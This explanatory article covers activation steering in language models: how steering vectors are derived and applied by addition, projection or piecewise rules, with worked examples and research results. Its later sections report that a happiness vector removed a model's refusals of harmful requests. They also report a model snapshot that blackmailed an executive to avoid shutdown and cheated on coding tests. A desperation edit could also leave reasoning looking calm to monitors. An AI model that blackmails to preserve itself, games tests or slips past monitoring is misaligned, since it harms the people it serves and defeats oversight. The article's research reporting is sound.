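# Activation steering by addition, projection and piecewise operations: how each edits a language model's activations

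## What does it mean to edit a model's activations?

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the intermediate results it computes as it runs. Developers change some of these results partway through the computation, and the model finishes its calculation from the edited values. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by rewriting the prompt or by training the model further, which alters its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Activation steering leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged.

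In a well-known 2024 demonstration, Templeton and colleagues isolated a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased it, the model began writing about the bridge. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes this case.

An edit of this kind needs a vector that represents a concept and a rule for applying that vector. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the wider field its name and listed three such rules, called operators: linear combination, a piecewise operation and projection.

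### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Truthfulness", for example, can become "truth", "ful" and "ness". The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which produces an updated vector for every token. An activation (also called a hidden state or a representation), written h, is the vector for one token at one layer. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 640 activations, each hundreds of numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

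ChatGPT, Claude and most other assistants run on transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

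*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers communicate by reading from it and adding to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes out the full sum. An activation at layer 20 equals the token's initial vector plus forty outputs, two from each layer so far.

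This makes the stream a convenient place to intervene. An engineer who adds a vector to it is doing what every layer does, and later layers receive the vector as one more term in the sum. Elhage and colleagues observe that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components delete information by reading it and writing out its negative. Later layers also compute their outputs from the altered sum, so those outputs change, and attention carries the change to the tokens that follow. The edit's formula therefore gives the exact change to the stream only at the layer where the edit is made.

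Layer normalisation complicates the picture. The attention and MLP parts do not normally work from the raw stream. They receive a copy of standardised size. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, give the formula, which applies to each token's vector x separately:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the entries of x and σ is their standard deviation. The learned vectors γ and β rescale and shift the individual entries, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Some models use RMSNorm, a version that takes less computation, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It does not subtract the mean, and it divides by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared entry.

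The vector (1, 7) has a root mean square of √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so dividing by it gives (0.2, 1.4). The vector (2, 14) has a root mean square of 10, so division gives the same result. Doubling a vector also doubles its root mean square, and the factors of two cancel. *Layer Normalization* (2016) contains the same result for full layer normalization, which also subtracts the mean.

An attention or MLP part therefore responds to an activation's direction and hardly at all to its length. Length still matters in the stream itself, because the standard arrangement normalises only the copies. Kan and colleagues note that the raw stream can then grow exponentially from layer to layer. Olmo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise what each part adds, which limits the growth to at most a linear rate. A steering vector of fixed length turns the activation less where the stream is longer. For example,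 adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to an activation of length 5 turns the activation by about 11 degrees, but adding it at right angles to an activation of length 50 turns that activation by about 1 degree.

### Measuring an activation along a direction

Four quantities describe how an activation relates to a vector v. We can illustrate them with two made-up activations, A = (3, 4) and B = (−1, 4), and the vector v = (1, 0).

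The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For A and v it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, and for B and v it is −1. The norm of a vector is its length, which equals the square root of its dot product with itself, so A has norm √(9 + 16) = 5.

The component along v is how far an activation extends in v's direction. It equals the dot product of the activation with v, after v is scaled to length one. Since v = (1, 0) already has length one, the components are 3 and −1. If v were (2, 0), the dot product with A would be 6, but the component would still be 3. The cosine is the component divided by the activation's norm. It depends only on the angle between the activation and v, and ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

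| | A = (3, 4) | B = (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Component along v | 3 | −1 |
| Norm | 5 | 4.12 |
| Cosine with v | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| Angle to v | 53° | 104° |

Suppose v stands for honesty. The first number is the amount of honesty in the activation, and the second number stands for everything else the model has encoded at that point, such as the topic, grammar and language. A and B have the same second number, but their honesty values have opposite signs.

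This example uses two numbers where a real activation has several thousand. In a real model, the honesty vector v would have non-zero entries nearly everywhere, and no single entry would mean "honesty". But Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of the residual stream have no special status, so rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. We can therefore choose axes so that v lies along the first one. The 4 then stands for the combined length of all the remaining coordinates.

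### The assumption that concepts are directions

The component along v is informative only if v represents a concept. Activation steering therefore relies on the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption. Under this hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions, the component along a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and changing that component changes the model's behaviour to match.

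Lee and colleagues trace part of the appeal of the linear representation hypothesis to a 2013 discovery about word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector roughly converts a masculine word into its feminine counterpart. A 2022 Anthropic paper extended the idea to the activations of neural networks in general, and it caught on quickly. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

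The word "linear" covers several claims. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three:

- a simple classifier can read the concept from the activation;
- moving the activation along a direction steers the output;
- the activation as a whole is a sum of such directions, each in some amount.

Barez and colleagues write an activation h as h ≈ s₁φ₁ + s₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the direction of a concept and each s is that concept's strength in the activation.

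A classifier can detect honesty in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information when it produces text. For this reason, Lee and colleagues separate the question of whether information is present from the question of whether the model uses it. Zou and colleagues likewise warn that a vector that works well for reading a concept may not work for controlling it. Testing whether a vector controls a concept requires an intervention on the model.

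Whether researchers find a direction that is present in a model's activations can depend on how they describe the concept. Nanda and colleagues studied a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the position of the pieces from its activations with linear classifiers. The classifiers were right 62 to 75 percent of the time when distinguishing black pieces from white ones, but accuracy reached 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers when they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation should always name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset.

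Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since models represent certain concepts, such as the days of the week, in other shapes. They also discuss superposition, the idea that models encode far more features than their activations have dimensions. If that is right, the directions cannot all be at right angles, only nearly so, and an edit along one direction will slightly change the components along many others.

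### Where a steering vector comes from

To find a vector for honesty, researchers collect activations from text where honesty is present and from text where it is absent, and then work out what separates the two groups. They must choose the inputs, the layer, and the token whose activation they record, which is often the last one. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) survey more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, and a popular recipe among them is also the simplest. It takes the mean activation of each group and subtracts one from the other:

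v = mean of h on positive inputs − mean of h on negative inputs

Suppose two honest prompts give activations (4, 1) and (2, 5), and their dishonest counterparts give (1, 2) and (−1, 4). The mean is (3, 3) for the honest prompts and (0, 3) for the dishonest ones, so the difference is (3, 0). Scaling it to length one gives v = (1, 0), the vector in the worked example. The second number varied between prompts for reasons unrelated to honesty, and averaging cancelled that variation.

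We can also subtract within each pair first, which gives (3, −1) and (3, 1), and then average the differences to get (3, 0) again. Either pair alone would have given a vector pointing in a slightly different direction. Early work relied on single pairs. In activation addition, a 2023 method, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activation for one prompt from the activation for another. Wehner and colleagues report that larger sets have since produced better vectors.

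The pairs should differ only in the concept, as when the same question follows two different instructions. If the honest answer to every multiple-choice question is option A, the vector may end up representing the letter A instead of honesty, so researchers shuffle the options.

Zou and colleagues mostly use a different calculation, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They first prompt the model using a template. For a concept such as truthfulness, they ask the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a passage. For a behaviour such as honesty, they tell it to pretend to be an honest or dishonest person. They group the resulting activations into pairs, typically 5 to 128 of them, subtract within each pair, and scale each difference to a standard length. Then they run PCA on the differences and keep the first principal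 component, which is called the reading vector.

For behaviours, Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every other difference before running PCA. Standard PCA measures variation around the average, and the differences (3, −1) and (3, 1) vary only in the second number, so without the flip PCA would return (0, 1), the irrelevant direction. Flipping the first difference gives (−3, 1) and (3, 1), which vary only in the first number, so PCA returns (1, 0). The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a final step uses labelled examples to determine which end means "more honest".

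The length of a difference-in-means vector is the distance between the two groups' means. A principal component is defined to have length one, so the coefficient α, the number that scales the steering vector, alone sets the size of the edit.

Zou and colleagues first used reading vectors for detection, with the dot product h·v as the score. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 2 chat models averaged 32 percent under the standard scoring method, which takes the answer that the model rates most probable. Picking the answer with the highest truthfulness score raised the average to between 57 and 61 percent, depending on the examples used to build the vector. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about truthfulness, but it does not yet establish that pushing them along the same vector would make the models' own answers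 more truthful.

A reading vector is the same for every input, which Zou and colleagues considered a drawback for control. Their alternative, the contrast vector, is computed for each input while the model is in use. They run the input under two opposed prompts, one asking for honesty and one for dishonesty, and take the difference between the two activations. They found this a significantly stronger baseline.

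Steering with contrast vectors takes extra computation on every input. When several layers are edited, an edit at layer 8 changes the activations at layer 11, so a contrast vector calculated beforehand for layer 11 would be out of date. Zou and colleagues therefore start with the earliest layer and calculate each later vector only after making the earlier edits. On TruthfulQA, they edited every third layer of the smallest Llama 2 chat model from layer 8 upwards, with a coefficient of 0.25.

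The meaning of "contrast vector" has since shifted. *ReFT* (2024), a paper on learning such edits by training, uses the term for the first principal component of differences across many prompt pairs, which is again a fixed vector. Researchers can also use the weights of a trained classifier as the vector, or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a sparse autoencoder.

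### The rule that applies the vector

Each of these recipes produces a vector the same length as an activation, but doesn't specify how to edit the activation with it. *ReFT* defines an intervention as a function that turns one activation into another, together with the token positions and the layer where it acts. The operator is the form of that function. Changing only the operator, while keeping the vector, positions and layer fixed, produces a different edit. Wehner and colleagues use the word "operator" differently. They call the vector a "concept operator" and the rule for applying it a "steering function".

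Zou and colleagues write R for the activation before the edit and R' for the activation after it. They leave out coefficients for simplicity and note that one can scale v to get the desired strength.

| Operator | Original formula | With h and a coefficient | Purpose according to Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear combination | R' = R ± v | h' = h + αv | Effects like stimulation (plus) or suppression (minus) |
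| Piecewise operation | R' = R + sign(R·v)v | h' = h + α sign(h·v)v | Conditional effects, in particular amplifying activity along v |
| Projection | R' = R − (R·v / ‖v‖²)v | h' = h − α(h·v / ‖v‖²)v | Eliminating the component along v |

A negative α in the first row gives suppression. The sign function in the second row returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. In the third row, ‖v‖ is the norm of v. The formula divides by it twice, once to turn the dot product into the component along v and once to scale v to length one. The formula therefore subtracts exactly the part of the activation that lies along v.

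The minus sign in the projection formula is easy to lose in copying, and without it the formula amplifies the component along v instead of removing it. *ReFT*, which restates all three rules with an explicit coefficient, includes the minus sign. So do Wehner and colleagues, who call the operation vector rejection. They list the same expression with a plus sign as a separate method, vector scaling.

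The purposes in the last column correspond to different kinds of experiment. Zou and colleagues recommend stimulating or suppressing a pattern of activity to test whether it causes a behaviour. To test whether the behaviour requires that pattern, they recommend removing it and measuring what the model can no longer do, much as neuroscientists learn from brain lesions. Addition suits the first test and projection suits the second, so the choice of operator can depend on a researcher's question as well as on the behaviour a developer wants.

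The formulas also differ in how much the change depends on the activation being edited. Linear combination doesn't use h·v, so it makes the same change to every activation. The piecewise operation uses only the sign of h·v, so it makes the same change to all activations for which that sign is the same. Projection removes the whole component along v, so the size of the change depends on the size of that component.

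Doubling the length of v doubles the change under linear combination and under the piecewise operation. It has no effect under projection, because the dot product and the final v both double while ‖v‖² quadruples. A coefficient of 1 therefore always removes the whole component along v in a projection, but in an addition it can make a small or very large change, depending on how long v is relative to the activation.

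## What does adding a vector do, and does more of it do more?

Addition replaces an activation h with h + αv. Zou and colleagues used it for most of their control experiments. With v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the edit adds 2 to the first number of every activation and leaves the second unchanged, so A = (3, 4) becomes (5, 4) and B = (−1, 4) becomes (1, 4).

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
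|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component along v | 3 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Norm | 5 | 6.40 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| Cosine with v | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Angle to v | 53° | 39° | 104° | 76° |

Both components rise by 2, so if v stands for honesty, A still has 4 more units of it than B. The norms and angles change by different amounts. A grows longer and turns 14 degrees towards v, while B turns 28 degrees and keeps its length because its component along v went from −1 to 1.

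This unevenness matters because, after layer normalisation, the attention and MLP parts depend on something closer to the cosine than to the component. B's cosine rises by nearly 0.5 and A's by less than 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.84 to 0.54. The same coefficient can therefore affect two tokens in one sentence quite differently.

The formula also adds the same amount regardless of how much of the concept is already there. The honest prompts that produced v had components of 4 and 2, an average of 3. A is already at 3, and the edit pushes it to 5, higher than either honest prompt. B needs a coefficient of 4 to reach 3, but the edit uses 2. No single coefficient brings both activations to 3, because A needs 0 and B needs 4.

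Zou and colleagues wanted a model to refuse harmful requests, but noted that adding a harmfulness vector everywhere could bias the model towards treating every instruction as harmful.

Adding a vector takes little compute. The term αv is the same for every token, so a developer can calculate it once or store it in the model as a bias (a constant that a layer adds to its output). If activations have 4,096 entries, the edit takes 4,096 additions per token at each edited layer, while the rest of a model that wide performs billions of operations per token.

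### From one pair of prompts to many

Activation addition (ActAdd), which uses a single pair of prompts, grew out of blog posts that Turner and colleagues wrote in 2023. Zou and colleagues found that taking the difference between the two prompts' activations at only the last token worked better than the original implementation.

Rimsky and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition (CAA) the same year. CAA still adds a vector, but computes it by averaging the differences over many pairs. In related work, Rimsky applied steering to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and to red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for ways to make a model misbehave.

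*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), a study of CAA, explains why steering appealed to researchers. Further training can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Steering may avoid this because it leaves the weights unchanged. A steering vector also takes up none of the limited space a model has for text, unlike worked examples in the prompt.

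### Honesty, bias and memorised text

Zou and colleagues tried addition on a wide range of behaviours. To steer honesty, they added or subtracted a reading vector while a model answered simple questions. One model correctly named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain, but after they subtracted the vector, it placed the highest mountain in the United States. When they prompted the model to lie, it did, and adding the vector restored the correct answer.

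The second half of that experiment is more persuasive, because many kinds of damage to a model would produce false answers but are unlikely to turn a false answer into a true one. Adding honesty vectors also raised TruthfulQA scores, though how much depended heavily on the type of vector.

Another experiment concerned bias in clinical vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary patients. When doctors or students use a language model to write them, the results can reflect stereotypes. For example, GPT-4 described the patient as a Black woman in 93 percent of its vignettes about sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Zou and colleagues derived a bias vector from pairs of sentences with and without racial stereotypes, and subtracted it from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters.

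| | Vignettes mentioning a woman | Vignettes mentioning a Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 93% |
| Llama 2, no steering | 97% | 60% |
| Llama 2, bias vector subtracted | 55% | 13% |

The sentences used to make the vector dealt only with race, but the share of women also fell. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the model has a single representation of bias covering race, gender and occupation. The result is also consistent with other explanations. For example, the vector may carry some information about gender that the sentences happened to include. The percentages measure how often each group appears, and a more even mix is not necessarily closer to the real patient population.

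They also used addition to edit a fact. They obtained a vector from sentences about the Eiffel Tower and copies with "Rome" in place of "Paris", and adding it made the model place the tower in Rome. The model still placed the Louvre in Paris, and it correctly inferred that the two landmarks were in different cities. A vector that only made "Rome" a more likely word would probably have made the model place the Louvre in Rome too.

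Zou and colleagues' experiment on memorised text, unlike the others, included a comparison with random vectors. The Llama 2 model they tested completed 89 percent of a set of famous quotations word for word. They built one memorisation vector from quotations and another from the opening lines of books.

| Edit | Exact completions, vector from quotations | Exact completions, vector from book openings |
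|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Random vector | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| Memorisation vector added | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Memorisation vector subtracted | 47.6% | 37.9% |

Subtracting the vectors roughly halved exact recall, while the random vectors barely changed it, so the direction of the edit mattered as well as its size. Adding the same vectors did not improve recall. Recall started at 89 percent, which left little room for improvement, but it fell a few points more than it did with random vectors. An edit can therefore work well in one direction without having the opposite effect when reversed.

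The largest change in behaviour they report came from emotion vectors. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused all 500 harmful instructions in a test set. Adding a sadness vector did not change this, but adding a happiness vector made the model comply with all 500. A developer who added the happiness vector only to make a chatbot more cheerful would also have removed its safeguards.

### Hundreds of concepts, and sums of them

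Later work extended addition to many more concepts. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) start with prompts, sometimes as few as 64, labeled by whether a concept is present. At each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor of the label from the activation. They then measure which directions in the activation most affect the prediction, retrain the predictor with more weight on those directions in its measure of similarity between activations, and repeat. The most influential direction, scaled to length one, becomes the steering vector for that layer.

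The method adds a vector at every layer and every token, with one coefficient for the whole model. Because the residual stream is a running sum, these edits accumulate. If the vectors at ten successive layers were identical and the coefficient were 1, the edits would add ten times that vector to the stream, plus any change they caused in the layers' own outputs. A coefficient from this method is therefore not comparable with one from an edit at a single layer.

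Beaglehole and colleagues steered models towards particular human languages, programming languages, scientific subjects and Shakespearean English, and found that earlier contrastive methods failed on some of their concepts. They also steered for two concepts at once by adding a weighted sum of the two vectors. For instance, with the vectors for "dishonesty" and "Shakespearean English" combined, a model gave dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. Other researchers had reported that their own methods failed when they combined vectors this way.

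The version of this study that *Science* published in 2026 covers 512 concepts. UC San Diego, where two of the researchers work, reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer, and that the team could not test closed commercial models such as Claude. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not usually give outsiders.

Anthropic researchers identified vectors for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and steered with them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. In one test, the model works as an email assistant and reads company mail showing that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Increasing the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and increasing the "calm" vector lowered it. The test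 used an early, unreleased snapshot of the model, and the released version rarely behaves this way.

A second test gave the model programming tasks with impossible requirements. Increasing "desperate" or reducing "calm" had a similar effect, making the model cheat more often by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Reducing "calm" also produced emotional outbursts in capital letters. After an increase in "desperate", the model's reasoning sometimes looked methodical and showed no emotion, so someone reading the output for signs of trouble could have missed that edit.

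### What happens as the coefficient grows

In these experiments a moderate push usually moved behaviour in the expected direction. It is natural to suppose that a bigger push would move it further, and the formula seems to promise as much, since doubling α doubles the change in the component. The cosine behaves differently:

| α | A becomes | Cosine of A | B becomes | Cosine of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
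| 0 | (3, 4) | 0.60 | (−1, 4) | −0.24 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 0.78 | (1, 4) | 0.24 |
| 5 | (8, 4) | 0.89 | (4, 4) | 0.71 |
| 10 | (13, 4) | 0.96 | (9, 4) | 0.91 |
| 20 | (23, 4) | 0.99 | (19, 4) | 0.98 |

The cosine can't exceed 1, so each further unit of α raises it less. The first unit raises A's cosine by 0.107, and the twenty-first raises it by 0.001. By then A and B point in almost the same direction, although their cosines started with opposite signs.

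The second number, which stands for everything else in the activation, is 4 in every row. Divided by the growing norm, A's second number falls from 0.80 at α = 0 to 0.17 at α = 20. Later layers therefore receive a standardised copy that is mostly honesty, with little left of what the model needs to write a sensible sentence. In this simple picture, raising the coefficient should at first add less and less effect, and then make the text incoherent.

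The sarcoidosis experiment shows the diminishing returns. As Zou and colleagues increased the coefficient on the bias vector, mentions of women and men settled at 50 percent each, and mentions of Black women fell and then levelled off. The arithmetic above may be part of the reason. The edit may also have nothing left to change once the stereotype has gone.

According to The Decoder, moderate steering with the "angry" vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmail more often, while strong steering led it to reveal the affair to the entire company, which gave away the secret that blackmail depends on. Stronger steering arguably still produced angrier behavior, since exposing someone in a rage is angrier than quietly threatening them. But a researcher who measured only the blackmail rate would see it rise and then fall, and might conclude that the vector had stopped working.

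### One direction, four tasks

The results so far are compatible with the idea that a direction stands for one concept and that adding more of it means more of that concept, at least until something breaks. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, attacks that idea directly. The note takes aim at two claims that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024:

- intensity as scaling: a stronger presence of a feature corresponds to a longer vector in the same direction;
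- composition as addition: the model represents two features together by the sum of their vectors.

Hewitt's first experiment added the same vector to a language model's activations at four different coefficients. Each coefficient steered the model towards a different task, and only that task. One task was to write responses that another model would judge negative in sentiment. Lengthening the vector that produced negative sentiment led to a different behaviour rather than more negative text.

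The second experiment produced two vectors that each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for a third task unrelated to either.

Hewitt obtained these vectors by gradient descent, the method developers use to train models. The procedure starts from an initial vector and adjusts its entries a little at a time so that the model assigns higher probability to example responses for the task. A penalty limits unnecessary changes to the model's predictions. Here the procedure could search for a vector that met several demands at once.

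A made-up example illustrates how a network could respond like this. An MLP contains many units that stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. Write r(x) for a unit that returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and let x be the component along v. The combination

r(x − 4) − 2r(x − 5) + r(x − 6)

equals 1 when x is 5, and 0 when x is below 4 or above 6. Adding v to activation A with α = 2 brings x to 5 and switches this combination on. With α = 4, x becomes 7 and the combination switches off again, while another one, tuned to values around 7, could switch on. The edit moved along a straight line, and the network's response changed in kind along the way.

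For a similar reason, adding two vectors together can have an effect that neither has alone. Suppose a unit computes r(x + y − 3), where y is the component along the second vector and both components start at zero. Raising either x or y by 2 leaves the unit's output at zero, but raising both by 2 gives r(1) = 1.

Researchers already knew of exceptions to the linear picture. Some models arrange the days of the week in a ring, and small recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) can learn layered representations of position. Hewitt regards the ring as a richer structure that linear methods can still read easily, and considers the recurrent networks too unlike today's language models to settle the question. The new experiments use common language models and ordinary steering goals.

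One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for a vector with almost any property. On this view, a vector built to do four things reveals little about vectors that come from the model's own activations, such as mean differences or sparse autoencoder features.

Hewitt disputes the distinction. Trained vectors steer better than mean differences while preserving text quality, so it isn't clear why the weaker vectors should count as the real ones. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, the average of many activations can also lie somewhere that no actual activation does, because averaging cancels the parts in which they differ. Hewitt invites anyone who finds the distinction important to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples. He accepts that such a definition may exist.

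Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give some support to this reply. They added components at right angles to steering vectors and found that the altered vectors steered almost as well, across several models and personality traits. Many different vectors can therefore produce nearly the same behaviour. If a mean-difference vector makes a model more honest, that does not show that the vector is the model's own direction for honesty.

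Even so, adding an unscaled mean-difference vector once moves the average dishonest activation exactly to the honest average, which a trained vector need not do. In the worked example, this vector was (3, 0) before any rescaling. For a typical dishonest prompt, a coefficient between 0 and 1 therefore leaves the edited activation between two regions where the model's activations ordinarily fall. A coefficient of 5 moves it far beyond both, where nothing in the data used to build the vector indicates how the model will respond.

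Other evidence suggests that scaling works within the ordinary range. As the Tylenol dose a user reports taking increases from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, Claude's activity along the "afraid" vector rises and its activity along the "calm" vector falls. Summing vectors can also work, as Beaglehole and colleagues found with dishonesty and Shakespearean English. Hewitt allows for such cases, saying that the experiments leave open whether some directions are truly linear.

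The experiments show that a language model can respond to a single direction in several unrelated ways. They don't show how often this happens with mean-difference vectors, because Hewitt's vectors were trained. The "angry" result suggests that behaviour can also change in kind with a vector that nobody designed to do this, though that change was milder, since both behaviours had some connection with anger. Small coefficients on a mean-difference vector probably have the effect the linear picture predicts more often than not, but large coefficients and sums of vectors need to be tested each time.

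### Choosing a coefficient

There is no standard starting value for α. Beaglehole and colleagues set it separately for each concept and each model. A developer who increases α gradually has to weigh the change in the target behaviour against the disturbance to everything else. For small edits, these two effects grow at different rates.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) derives the rate for the disturbance. The paper deals with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps instead of writing one token after another, but the argument needs only a smooth path from the activation to the output. It measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL is zero when the two are identical and can never be negative. With no edit, α is zero and so is the KL. Since the curve can't go below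 zero on either side of that point, it must be flat there, and the first term that matters is the squared one:

KL ≈ ½ c α²

Doubling a small coefficient therefore quadruples the disturbance. The probability of the desired behaviour, by contrast, can rise or fall as α moves away from zero, so for small edits it generally changes in proportion to α. Going from α = 0.1 to α = 0.3 would roughly triple the benefit and multiply the disturbance by nine. This is a good reason to begin with small edits, although both approximations fail as the coefficient grows.

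The number c depends on the vector and on the activation:

c = (Jv)ᵀ F (Jv)

J describes how the model's raw scores for each possible next token, called logits, respond to small changes in the activation. F describes how the probabilities respond to changes in the logits. The product Jv is the vector's effect on the logits. If v raised every logit by the same amount, the probabilities would not change and c would be zero, but a steering vector will hardly ever do that. J and F vary from one activation to the next, so c does too, and a coefficient that barely changes the output at one point in a text can change it considerably at another.

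For the same reason, testing two vectors at the same coefficient is not a fair comparison. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) instead compares the steering effects of different directions when each changes the model's predictions on a set of neutral sentences by the same small amount. This amount is the average KL between predictions with and without the edit, and it is fixed in advance for each model and concept. According to the paper, two edits that change predictions on neutral text equally may still differ in how much they disturb the task of interest.

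Researchers can check for that by testing the model's abilities directly. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 review, reports that steering vectors tend to make models perform worse, often by a large margin, and that many papers either leave this out or measure it in ways that understate the loss. It recommends running small versions of popular benchmarks with the edit in place, and measuring how much worse the steered model predicts high-quality text. Running both tests at several coefficients would show how much ability the model loses with each increase in steering.

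## What does projecting a direction out remove, and what does it leave?

Projection, also called directional ablation, sets every activation's component along v to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Addition instead moves every activation by the same amount along v.

To derive the formula, subtract some multiple t of v from the activation h and require the result to have no component along v. This means that (h − tv)·v = 0, so t = h·v / ‖v‖², and

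h' = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v

For A = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), t is 3 and the result is (0, 4). For B = (−1, 4), t is −1. Subtracting −1 times v is the same as adding v, so B also becomes (0, 4).

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component along v | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Norm | 5 | 4 | 4.12 | 4 |
| Cosine with v | 0.60 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Angle to v | 53° | 90° | 104° | 90° |

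If v represents honesty, this edit makes A less honest and B more honest. A developer who wants only the first effect needs an edit that removes positive components and leaves negative ones unchanged.

A and B started 4 units apart along v, and projection turns both into (0, 4). Projection can't be undone, because (0, 4) could have come from either one. Addition keeps them 4 units apart, and anyone who knows α and v can undo it by subtracting αv.

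Projecting out v a second time changes nothing, since no component along v is left to remove. The length of v also doesn't affect the result, since the formula divides it out.

### Removing half of the component, or twice as much

The removed part can carry a coefficient. Write it c, to keep it apart from the α of addition:

h' = h − c(h·v / ‖v‖²)v

The component along v becomes 1 − c times what it was.

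| c | Effect on the component | A becomes | B becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | doubles | (6, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| 0 | none | (3, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| 0.5 | halves | (1.5, 4) | (−0.5, 4) |
| 1 | disappears | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 2 | changes sign | (−3, 4) | (1, 4) |

Only c = 1 erases the difference between A and B. At c = 2 the edit is a reflection, which keeps each activation's norm and swaps the two sides of the concept. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues use this reflection in *MidSteer* (2026) to switch one concept for another. They note that a developer can build such edits into the model's weights.

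A reflection swaps two concepts in both directions, which is often not what a developer wants. Gaintseva and colleagues used one to turn horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator, but it also turned motorcycles into horses. On prompts for motorcycles, the images' similarity score for "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9, and their score for "horse" rose from 51.8 to 68.3. The researchers' own method, which only maps the first concept onto the second, left both scores almost unchanged.

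Values of c above 2 flip the component's sign and increase its magnitude. At c = 5, a component of 3 becomes −12. When Gaintseva and colleagues used this setting to turn toxicity into helpfulness in a Llama 2 chat model, toxicity did not fall, and the model's average score for writing about unrelated subjects dropped from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10.

### When zero is the wrong place to stop

In the worked example, projection moves an activation to the dishonest average along v only because the numbers chosen put that average at 0. Suppose instead that the components of ordinary activations along v cluster around 2 and are rarely near 0, with B a rare exception. Projection then sets every component along v to 0, a value that later layers have rarely received. An affine edit projects, then adds back a fixed reference amount along v. With a reference of 2, A and B both become (2, 4).

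Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that zero is an unjustified default. Typical activations often lie far from it, and the usual level of most behaviours in a model is not "none". Write r⁺ for the mean activation when a behaviour is present, r⁻ for the mean when it is absent, r for r⁺ − r⁻, and proj(x) for the part of x that lies along r. Their edit is

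h' = h − proj(h) + proj(r⁻) + αr

Two requirements lead to this formula. Edited activations should match r⁻ along r at α = 0, which fixes the reference amount, and r⁺ at α = 1, which fixes the length of r. Addition uses only the terms h and αr, and projection uses only h − proj(h).

In the worked example, r⁻ is (0, 3), r⁺ is (3, 3) and r is (3, 0). Setting α to 1 moves both A and B to (3, 4), which matches the honest average along v. Addition with a single coefficient could not move both there.

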